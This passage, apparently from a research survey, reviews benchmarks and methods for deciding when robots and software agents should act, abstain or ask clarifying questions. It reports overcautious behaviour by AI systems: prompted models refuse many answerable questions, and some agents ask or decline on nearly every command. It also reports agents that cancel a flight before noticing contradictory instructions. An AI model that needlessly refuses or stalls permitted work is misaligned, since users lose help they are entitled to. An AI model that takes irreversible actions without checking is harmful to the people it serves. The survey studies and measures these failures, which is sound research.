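Yeke and colleagues added a policy to the prompt telling the model that it may abstain, and the abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. But their main test contains only commands that call for abstaining, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results do not show whether the two models still carried out clear commands.

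AbstainEQA does include answerable questions, and a similar instruction led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse many of those too. With a few sentences added to its prompt, the model abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. Its wrongful refusals rose slightly more, from about 9% of the answerable questions to about 58%, and overall accuracy stayed near 60%. When a more detailed prompt listed the reasons to abstain, a navigating agent refused practically every question, answerable or not.

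Fine-tuning on AbstainEQA greatly improved the scores, but the models had learned to rely on certain words, such as "who", that tend to appear in unanswerable questions. After fine-tuning, the same model abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, and 89.1% of its abstentions were correct. The scores barely changed when the researchers trained it with randomized images, and a small text classifier that received no images did about as well. When asked what the painting on the wall depicted, one fine-tuned model asked which painting the user meant, whether the room had three paintings or one.

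### Missing details in Minecraft

An agent can ask the user to clarify a command only if its builders have given it a way to do so. *AmbiBench* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps. AutoGLM, which cannot ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Agents that could ask questions but were weaker at carrying out tasks outperformed stronger ones on ambiguous instructions.

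In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a code-writing agent for Minecraft that can ask players for missing details. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, splits each request into a short plan of subtasks and lists the details each subtask requires. If a detail is missing, the software has the agent ask a single question. For example, a player who types "get me a pick_axe" when several are in storage should get the reply "Which pickaxe, iron or diamond?" The agent saves the answer and can reuse it later.

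The agent can also ask useful questions that it doesn't need to ask. In another of the team's illustrations, a player asks for 20 oak logs and the agent asks whether there are oak trees nearby. The command has only one sensible reading, and the agent could look for itself. The answer shrinks its search radius from 100 blocks to 10, which may or may not justify interrupting the player.

Eight experienced players tried the agent on 44 tasks of their own, made up of 216 subtasks. It failed 71 of the subtasks, about a third. Mohan Doss and colleagues itemize 52 breakdowns:

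| Cause | Breakdowns |
|---|---|
| Faulty code or failed execution | 24 |
| Missing or misused items | 10 |
| Ambiguous or unclear meaning | 7 |
| References the agent could not resolve, such as "the block I'm looking at" | 6 |
| Shifting or ill-defined destinations | 5 |

Only 13 of the 52 clearly concern the meaning of the player's words, and at most 18 do if the unclear destinations count as well. Faulty code was a bigger problem for this agent than unclear language. That may be partly because the system asks for missing details, but nobody ran it without the questions, so their effect is unknown. The test also covers just one old model. (Hidden prerequisites, like those in MineExplorer, are a separate difficulty.)

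The players also adapted, and began adding coordinates and naming the tool or furnace they meant. Five of the eight eventually completed a previously failed task by simplifying the goal, clarifying a detail or guiding the agent by hand. A benchmark with fixed commands doesn't allow this kind of repair, so it may overstate the harm an unclear command would do in a conversation.

### Measuring both errors at once

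One benchmark can measure over-guessing and over-stalling together if it contains both clear and ambiguous commands. Let G be the share of ambiguous commands on which an agent goes ahead, and S the share of clear commands on which it asks or declines. An agent that pays no attention to the scene and asks at random, with probability p, has

G = 1 − p and S = p, so G + S = 1

A sum well below 100% therefore means the agent can tell ambiguous commands from clear ones. If the sum stays the same while G falls, the agent has only become more cautious.

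Ambi3D, the benchmark from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, contains 22,081 instructions for 703 real indoor scenes, and slightly more than half of them are ambiguous. Human experts wrote many of the clear ones to sound ambiguous, for instance by mentioning "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. This makes it harder for a model to succeed from the words alone. The model only has to judge whether an instruction is ambiguous, not carry it out.

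*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with written lists of the objects in the room. In one pair, the clear version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the ambiguous version asks for coffee in a mug, when there is also a glass one. Ivanova and colleagues expect the agent to ask a question only if the choice depends on the user's preferences, as it does in 42% of the pairs. In the others, the agent should use common sense or knowledge of safety. For example, a robot that has to heat chicken wings in the microwave should pick a microwave-safe plate without asking. AmbiK therefore includes commands that are closer to terse than to ambiguous, and penalizes agents that ask about them.

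The three benchmarks' published scores are enough to calculate both errors. For AmbiK, the figures compare tasks that depend on preferences with fully specified ones. The methods KnowNo and LofreeCP use a model's uncertainty to decide whether to ask.

| Benchmark | System | Over-guessing (G) | Over-stalling (S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi3D | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 97% | 2% | 99% |
| Ambi3D | LLaVA-Video | 8% | 79% | 88% |
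| Ambi3D | Qwen3-VL | 63% | 22% | 84% |
| Ambi3D | AmbiVer | 35% | 32% | 68% |
| AmbiK | GPT-4 with KnowNo | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AmbiK | Llama-2-7B with LofreeCP | 1% | 100% | 101% |
| AbstainEQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71% | 9% | 80% |
| AbstainEQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told it may abstain | 24% | 58% | 82% |
| AbstainEQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 4% | 60% |

(The sums use unrounded figures.)

LLaVA-NeXT-Video called nearly every instruction clear, while LLaVA-Video called most of them ambiguous. A test with only ambiguous instructions would have ranked LLaVA-Video far ahead, although it was only slightly better at telling the two kinds apart. Of the AmbiK systems in the table, one never asked and the other nearly always did. In AbstainEQA, the cautious prompt moved errors from one column to the other and left the sum almost unchanged, as the two rows for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show.

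Results from AmbiVer, the Ambi3D team's own system, suggest that part of the difficulty lies in counting objects. AmbiVer finds everything in a video of the room that might match the command, works out which views show the same object, and passes the result to Qwen3-VL along with a map of the room. Without the step that merges views, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, because one chair filmed from two angles looked like two. A robot with that fault would ask which chair the user meant even when the room had only one.

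More recent models seem to do better, at least in software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models that act through software tools. In 38.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks, the agent changed something before asking. On clear tasks, the rate of unnecessary questions, counting only those that left the task unfinished, ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both error rates are lower than for most of the systems in the table, but these agents did not have to recognize objects from images, so the result may not apply to robots.

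None of these benchmarks gives an agent full, terse and ambiguous versions of the same command and requires it to act on them in a physical or simulated room. VagueBench has no ambiguous commands, so it doesn't penalize an agent that never asks for clarification. Ambi3D and AmbiK test an agent's decision about an ambiguous command but don't require it to carry the command out.

How to weigh wrong guesses against needless refusals depends on the question, even when a benchmark measures both. In the survey for AbstainEQA, about a third of people's questions were unanswerable. At that rate, the cautious prompt would prevent about 15 wrong guesses by Qwen2.5-VL-7B in every 100 questions but cause about 33 needless refusals, so it is worth using only if a wrong guess does more than twice as much harm as a needless refusal. A wrong guess might well be that harmful when an elderly user asks whether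 the bathroom floor is wet and the robot has not been in the bathroom. If the question is about the color of a cushion, the user would probably prefer a guess.

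## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A question interrupts the user and delays the task, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask one. One rule is to ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption and delay. Another is to ask whenever more than one action remains plausible, using past cases to decide what counts as plausible.

### The value of an answer

Suppose a user tells a robot "bring me the mug" and there are three mugs on the counter. The robot estimates a probability of 0.5 that the user wants the blue one, 0.3 the red one and 0.2 the green one. It scores +1 for bringing the right mug and −1 for bringing a wrong one. Asking a question lowers the score by c and always gets a correct answer.

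If the robot acts now, its best choice is the blue mug, with an expected payoff of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

If the robot asks, it always brings the right mug and scores 1 − c. The answer is therefore worth 1, and the robot should ask if c is less than 1. If the robot instead assigns a probability of 0.95 to the blue mug, acting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Asking is still worth 1 − c, so the robot should ask only if c is less than 0.10.

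More generally, let p be the probability of the likeliest reading and L the loss from a wrong choice. The robot should ask when

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

Stakes matter as much as doubt in this rule. If the wrong mug is an heirloom that the robot might break, L could be 19. A robot that is 95% sure should ask even if the question costs almost 1, as should the robot that was 50% sure about ordinary mugs.

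The wording of the question also affects its value. If the robot in the first example asks "The blue one?" and hears "no", the probabilities become 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green, and bringing the red mug is worth 0.2. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for "Which mug?".

A robot can also find out what the user wants by acting and being corrected. Suppose bringing the wrong mug does no harm and the user just says "no, the green one", but the correction and second trip together reduce the payoff by k. Acting first is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − k) = 1 − k/2, so the robot should ask only if the penalty for asking, c, is less than k/2. This reasoning doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as slicing an apple.

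*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure called REVOIR for language-model agents. In the question-answering version, a language model lists five things the user might mean and estimates the probability of each by scoring how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five possible questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how good the agent's response would be afterward. Each question is penalized according to how many words the user has to read and write. REVOIR asks the best question only if its value after this penalty is higher than the value of acting now, which can include the chance of a later correction.

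One test used ADAPT, a text simulation of a household in which an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but used one eleventh as many questions as that agent. The examples therefore seem to account for REVOIR's lead of about six points over the agent that always asked, while the decision rule reduced the number of questions.

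A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. ReAct is an agent that reasons in words before each step and has no explicit rule for asking clarifying questions.

| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Questions and corrections per conversation |
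|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| ReAct | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 0.541 | 11.9 |

Here the rule saved the user effort but did not improve the answers. Most of that saving disappeared when the first answer ended the conversation. With about four questions each, REVOIR scored 0.544 and ReAct 0.541, and REVOIR processed more than six times as much text. But with larger models, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct.

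The poor result in the last row shows why reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal. An agent that asks until it is sure will ask which of two identical mugs the user wants. The answer removes a full bit of uncertainty but doesn't improve the outcome for the user.

These tests involved no physical robot and no real users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's judgment on 72 of 89 answers, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users might have made fewer corrections. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. In the household test, it asked all its questions before acting, so it could not check whether two of the mugs were dirty.

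### KnowNo and conformal prediction

The value-of-information rule requires someone to assign a number to how bad it would be to choose the wrong mug. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which instead requires the user only to choose ε, the share of tasks the robot may get wrong. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

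1. A language model reads the command and a description of the scene and writes four candidate actions, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids penalizing an action because its description is long.
3. Before deployment, the researchers run these steps on N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. The calibration score of an example is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.
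4. They sort the calibration scores from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose among them.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. With ε at 0.15, the rank is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. If the 341st score is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. These are the blue mug (0.5) and the red one (0.3), so it asks "The blue mug or the red one?" A user who wanted the green mug has to stop the robot, and the attempt counts as a failure. If the blue mug has a probability of 0.95 instead, it is the only option left and the robot fetches it.

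The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its own score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 ranks. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the correct option is in the set. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter rank, so that the promise holds with 99% confidence for one fixed set of examples.)

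KnowNo can meet its target success rate even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In office-kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor options labeled D and E regardless of what they stood for. Without asking for help, PaLM 2 chose correctly 62% of the time.

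The guarantee covers choosing the right action but not carrying it out. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 15% of commands are ambiguous, a robot could meet an 85% target by getting every clear command right and every ambiguous one wrong. All errors also count equally, so the threshold is the same for bringing the wrong mug and for putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

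### Unfamiliar homes and many steps

The argument about ranks depends on new scenarios coming from the same source as the examples, an assumption that easily fails in an open environment. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may move to another with different objects and a user who phrases things differently. The 85% then no longer holds, and the robot gets no warning. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples in the user's own home. Labeling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences, which is feasible once but tedious to repeat every time the household changes.

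KnowNo also assumes that the user answers correctly and that the text given to the language model mentions every relevant object. If the camera software misses the green mug, the user can get it only if option E passes the threshold.

Errors accumulate over long tasks. If a robot has a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of choosing correctly at all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by its worst step, so a threshold that covers 75% of sequences covers every step in them. In a test where a robot arm sorted three toy foods by the user's tastes, the system's plans were correct in 76% of trials, just above the 75% target.

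The drawback was that the robot asked questions often, at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Longer tasks would probably make this worse, since each extra step is another chance for a bad score, which loosens the threshold for all steps. The calibration sequences also include only cases where the robot carried out every earlier step correctly, so they don't cover situations that follow a mistake, such as dropping an egg.

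*LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible for the robot, so that the score better reflects the chance of success.

### Acting, asking or learning

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, add a third option for when the robot understands the command but cannot carry it out. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, draws ten candidate movements from the robot's policy. A learned simulator predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, for example that the block ends up in the right-hand hole. A second model compares these descriptions with the command and scores them, along with the option "none of the above". A conformal threshold then leaves a set of options:

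- If the set holds one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds several options, the robot asks the user.
- If it holds only "none of the above", a person steers the arm by remote control, and the robot learns from the correction.

A question would be useless in the last case. If the user wants the left-hand hole but all ten movements lead to the right-hand one, the robot needs training.

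Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, marked clean and dirty. The table shows the results for 20 ambiguous commands. The policy alone succeeded on 35% of them.

| System | Succeeded | Acted wrongly | Rightly sought help | Needlessly sought help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model picks the movement | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with clarifying questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
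| The same, after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and questions cut wrong actions from eight in 20 trials to two. Learning then added three more successful trials, but wrong actions rose to four. The more capable robot no longer asked for help, even when it should have. On clear commands, adding questions raised the success rate only slightly, from 80% to 85%.

The method also needed less human effort. People had to step in for about 6% of the robot's steps on this task, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. (A question counted as one step.)

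The final system met its target of succeeding in 85% of trials across clear and ambiguous commands, though it fell somewhat short when inserting blocks. The test commands came from the same list as the calibration commands, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work in an unfamiliar home.

This method probably asks more often than KnowNo would. When several actions are acceptable, KnowNo requires the set to contain at least one of them, while Yuan and colleagues require all of them so that the robot doesn't guess at an unstated preference. If a user asks for a soda and would accept either Coke or Sprite, KnowNo may let the robot bring one, while the stricter rule tends to make it ask which.

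### Doubt about the command and doubt about the action

An agent may report low confidence because the command is unclear or because the task is hard, and only an unclear command calls for a question to the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for its doubt about the request. The doubt score runs from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent must ask if it reaches 0.5.

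Matsnev tested five language models on up to 100 household tasks each in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Half the commands did not specify the object or destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". The baseline reported a single confidence score and could ask whenever it judged the goal unclear. The published scores are enough to calculate over-guessing (G, never asking about an unclear command) and over-stalling (S, asking about a clear one). As before, a lower sum of G and S is better.

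| Model | One score: G | S | Sum | Two scores: G | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 15% | 89% | 52% | 3% | 54% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95% | 0% | 95% | 39% | 23% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 17% | 97% | 27% | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 70% | 14% | 84% | 26% | 49% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 10% | 39% | 49% | 7% | 66% | 73% |

(The sums use unrounded figures.)

Four of the five models became better at telling clear commands from unclear ones. DeepSeek became worse, and its success rate fell from 54% to 23%. The cause may be the threshold, the level of reported doubt above which a model asks a question. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's two error rates fell to 2% and 24%, the best result of any model. The same change made GPT-5.1 ask about only 4% of unclear commands. A reported doubt of 0.6 evidently means different things for different models, so each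 model needs its own threshold, and finding one requires labeled examples.

The extra reporting also slightly lowered average task success, from 28.6% to 27.0% across the five models and five benchmarks. Matsnev found that in some failed attempts the agent had used most of its reasoning to consider whether the goal was clear and little to decide what to do.

The commands in this test were also unusually easy to recognize as incomplete. "Put a mug somewhere" is vague from its wording alone, while "bring me the mug" is ambiguous only if the room has several mugs. In the online shopping version, where the commands lacked details such as color, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only a tenth of the unclear requests.

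### When people ask

People's behavior gives some idea of what users would expect from a robot. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, split evenly between two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them.

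When there were eight drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure. When there were four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but unsure participants more often listed everything. A safe and easy alternative can also make a question unnecessary. For example, a robot that can carry two mugs at once can bring both instead of asking which one to bring.

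Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now rather than with full information:

expected regret = Σ P(goal) × (payoff of the best action for that goal − payoff of the chosen action)

For the robot that picks the blue mug with a 0.5 probability of being right, expected regret is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the value of the answer calculated earlier. At a probability of 0.95, it is 0.1. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret. At the average fitted values, the formula predicts questions in about 62% of cases with eight drinks and high uncertainty, 49% with eight drinks and low uncertainty, and 44% with four drinks at either level of uncertainty. The model matched the rate of questions well but did not capture a tendency to choose the answer that came last in the description.

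A second experiment, with 120 people, used requests for action. A friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and participants rated how likely they were to ask or to open one. Having several options instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but three options raised it no more than two did. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about four points.

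Like KnowNo, people in this experiment decided whether to ask based mostly on whether more than one option was open. Unlike KnowNo, they also considered the stakes, but less than the value-of-information rule would suggest if a wrong door is much worse than a wrong cabinet. They were less inclined to ask "which" questions than questions about how or when to do something. The situations were imagined, and the researchers did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so the results cannot show how many interruptions a user would tolerate from a robot.

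### The model's own probabilities

All the rules for agents start from a language model's estimates, which are often wrong, so an agent can apply a rule correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the true probabilities of the three mugs are 0.5 for the blue one and 0.3 and 0.2 for the others, but the model gives the blue one 0.95, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.2. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.90 and asking 0.80, so it acts. Its true expected payoff from acting is 0, while asking would have given it 0.80.

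Models are often overconfident. In Matsnev's tests, all five models were overconfident on every benchmark, with every method of reporting confidence. This fits the results in the previous section, where vision-language models almost never detected that a description matched several objects. A model that has not detected the second mug assigns it no probability, so no decision rule will lead to a question.

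More reasoning does not reliably help agents decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ReAct agents asked very few questions when their models reasoned at length, apparently because the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers. But when Yuan and colleagues had their model reason step by step before scoring the options, it often treated everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked almost every time.

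A more structured prompt worked better in their experiments. They had the model first list what the user might want, with a probability for each intent, and then score the options separately for each intent:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intent) × P(intent | command)

A user might say "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" when all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole. If the model is asked directly which movement to choose, it picks the right-hand hole with great confidence. If it is first asked what the user might intend, it has to consider that the user may be left-handed, and it gives some of the probability to "none of the above". On all three tasks tested, asking about intents first gave the best balance between keeping the correct options in the set and avoiding needless questions.

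Conformal prediction can correct for a model that is always too confident, but it cannot make the model better at telling clear cases from unclear ones. If a model gives 0.99 to its first choice whether or not that choice is right, a strict threshold lets the robot act on every command, and a loose one admits so many options that the robot asks almost every time. This may be why one conformal method in the AmbiK results above never asked and another nearly always did.

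Another weakness of the value-of-information rule is that the payoffs are estimates too. REVOIR uses a language model to judge how good an answer would be for each intent. A robot would have to predict the physical consequences of a mistake, and researchers seldom test this skill on its own. Of 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions.

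A robot in use could gather some of the evidence it needs to correct its probabilities. Each time it asks "The blue mug or the red one?", the answer shows whether its first choice would have been right. But it gets these answers only when its confidence is already low. When it brings the wrong mug with high confidence, it gets no correction unless the user complains. Its owner would have to make it ask now and then even when its confidence is high, or train it on examples in which it was confident but wrong.

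## Can agents be trained to ask good questions?

The rules in the previous section specify when an agent should ask, but they cannot make it good at asking, whereas training might. An agent has to decide that it needs to ask, ask a question whose answer shows which of the likely meanings is intended, and act correctly on the answer. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, a robot told to bring the mug might notice that there are three, ask whether the user would like coffee, and still not know which mug to bring.

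### Why agents ask too little

Language models seldom ask questions, even when they can recognize that a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which tested models on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, found that they typically answered more than 95% of the time and hardly ever asked for clarification. Models from the Claude family asked most often. An agent can inherit the ability to ask from its language model, as *SIMA 2* reports of Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, but it may still not ask often enough.

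In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models' skill at solving tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at recognizing when to refuse or ask. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of software tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other contains a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should make the agent refuse or ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

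One likely cause is how developers train language models. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, note that models learn mainly to answer questions and get little guidance on when to ask them. To a rater, a clarifying question looks like extra work beside an answer that seems finished. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) corrects for this by having annotators judge the responses after the conversation continues. They prefer the question only if the answer it leads to fits what they meant better than the direct answer does. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

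Demonstrations don't help much either, because they contain few questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people do not commonly respond to ambiguous language with a question, and when they do, they have often already acted and want to check that they got it right. Recordings of operators controlling robots probably contain even fewer questions, since an operator who has set up a scene for one task already knows what the command means.

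### Ask-to-Act: learning by trial and error

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to ask questions. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a user who wants one particular cup says something like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several. The robot doesn't know where the cups are, so it has to explore to find out what the choices are. The cups may differ in color, location, size or a combination of these, and the robot needs one to four questions to identify the right one.

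The researchers simplified both the movement and the conversation. At each step, the robot either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table, or asks a question. All its questions are yes-or-no questions about what the object is, where it is or how big it is, such as "Is it the red cup?" A language model that knows which object the user wants answers them.

A language model also helps write the reward. Before training, the researchers gave Llama 3 a text description of each scene, including the target object, and had it list the necessary subgoals and all the efficient sequences of questions. At each step of training, the robot then receives

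r = 10 × [success] + 2.5 × [subgoal reached] + [useful question] / K − 0.05 × [question over budget] − 0.01

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and K is the minimum number of questions the task requires. Suppose four cups of different colors stand on one table and the user has said that the red one is wrong. Asking "Is it the blue cup?" then earns a reward, but asking "Is it on the table?" does not, because the answer would not rule out any of the remaining cups. The final 0.01 is a penalty for every step.

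The policy is a vision-language model with half a billion parameters. It receives the command along with its past images, actions and answers, then tries a skill or asks a question. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then raises the probability of choices that earned more reward than expected. Training ran for 50 million steps in 192 parallel copies of the simulator.

The tests took place in 20 homes not used in training. The "unseen scenes" test involved familiar kinds of ambiguity, while the "unseen tasks" test also introduced new ones. For example, the robot might have to choose among three or four objects of different colors after practicing with only two.

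| Agent | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks | Questions asked, as a multiple of the minimum (scenes / tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among objects of the right kind | 37.3% | 23.7% | none |
| Reinforcement learning, no questions allowed | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, using text notes on what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 / 2.2 |
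| GPT-4o, using a full text map of the home | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with questions | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

(The two versions of GPT-4o that used text also had worked examples in their prompts.)

The robot needed to ask questions, since the version that could not ask did no better than random choice. But much of the difficulty was in finding and keeping track of the cups. With a complete map, GPT-4o solved nearly every task without any training, but its success rate fell by 34 and 46 points when it had to explore. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do considerably better from camera images.

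The imitating model still asked too few questions, even though its demonstrations included them. It learned from about 40,000 successful examples in which a scripted expert explored, asked the right questions and delivered the object. On unseen tasks, it asked only 80% as many questions as the tasks required.

Rewarding only completed tasks worked even worse: the robot never asked a question and never succeeded. In principle, a reward for success also rewards useful questions, but the robot would have to find the cups, ask useful questions, interpret the answers and deliver the right cup, all by luck, before it received any reward. When subgoals were rewarded as well, the robot learned to ask questions but not which ones to ask. In unseen scenes, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded only 34.9% of the time.

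The best policy was not economical either. Ramrakhya and colleagues measure this with an efficiency score:

efficiency = [success] / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

A success with exactly K relevant questions scores 1, and one extra question halves the score. The policy averaged 0.63 in unseen scenes and 0.32 on unseen tasks. Dividing these averages by the success rates gives about 0.70 and 0.50 per successful attempt. A typical success on unseen tasks, which involved new kinds of ambiguity, therefore had roughly one question too many or too few. The researchers also trained versions that could ask up to four extra questions without a penalty, and the versions allowed more questions succeeded more often.

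Every task requires at least one question, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot would also ask when the command is clear. A robot trained only on ambiguous commands might well ask every time.

### Ask-to-Clarify: asking before moving a real arm

In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a system that talks to a person and then controls a real robot arm directly. It joins two models. A two-billion-parameter dialogue model receives the image and the command and asks questions. A diffusion model produces the movements by refining random numbers step by step into a sequence of 50 motor commands.

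A connection module between them adjusts the image features according to the command:

adjusted feature = γ(command) × feature + β(command)

The numbers γ and β depend on the clarified command, so "apple" and "orange" give the action model different inputs from the same picture. By contrast, in OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs used for comparison, the internal signals for "apple", "peach" and "orange" were more than 98% similar, and the model failed every attempt. A clarifying question would not help an agent like this, because the answer would not change its movements.

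Training has two stages. In the first, the dialogue model learns from conversations that a larger language model wrote about pictures of similar objects, such as two blocks that differ only in color. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous command and reaches a clear one through questions and answers. The dialogue model also learns to mark its output with one of four signals, which tell a simple program what to do next. The program waits for the user if the command is ambiguous, passes the command back to the dialogue model once it is clear, starts the arm if the arm should act, and stops if the arm should refuse because the target is missing.

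In the second stage, the researchers freeze the dialogue model and train the connection module and the action model on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks. With the dialogue model frozen, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with ambiguous commands and 27 of 30 with clear ones. When the researchers kept training the language part of the dialogue model, the robot failed all 60 attempts.

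The eight tasks were to put one of three fruits on a plate, pour water from one of three cups, or stack two blocks in one of two orders. The robot attempted each task 20 times, and people answered its questions. The comparison policy was π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence.

| Kind of task | Ask-to-Clarify, given an ambiguous command | π0, given the clear command |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fruit on the plate | 57 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
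| Pour from a cup | 59 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Stack the blocks | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

These are good results for a robot that had to work out the command first. But they don't measure the benefit of asking, because π0 was already given what the user wanted. Most of the difference came from stacking, where the new system was better at moving the blocks.

A smaller test, more informative about the dialogue, paired π0 with a separate 72-billion-parameter vision-language model that talked to the user. The pair succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts when the target was on the table, compared with 27 of 30 for Ask-to-Clarify, and both systems correctly refused all 30 times when the target was absent. Building the dialogue into the robot's own model evidently saves a lot of computation, but a good conversational model paired with an ordinary policy may work about as well.

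Ask-to-Clarify was also tested on the same eight tasks used in its demonstrations, and a user could resolve the ambiguity in each by naming a fruit or a color. It has not been tested on new kinds of ambiguity, which lowered success by about 25 points in Ask-to-Act.

### Informative questions and useful questions

Trainers also have to decide what counts as a good question. Deng and colleagues reward information. They trained a small language model, the clarifier, to watch a customer-service agent at work and question the user when a software call suggests that something is missing. The reward for a question is

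R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

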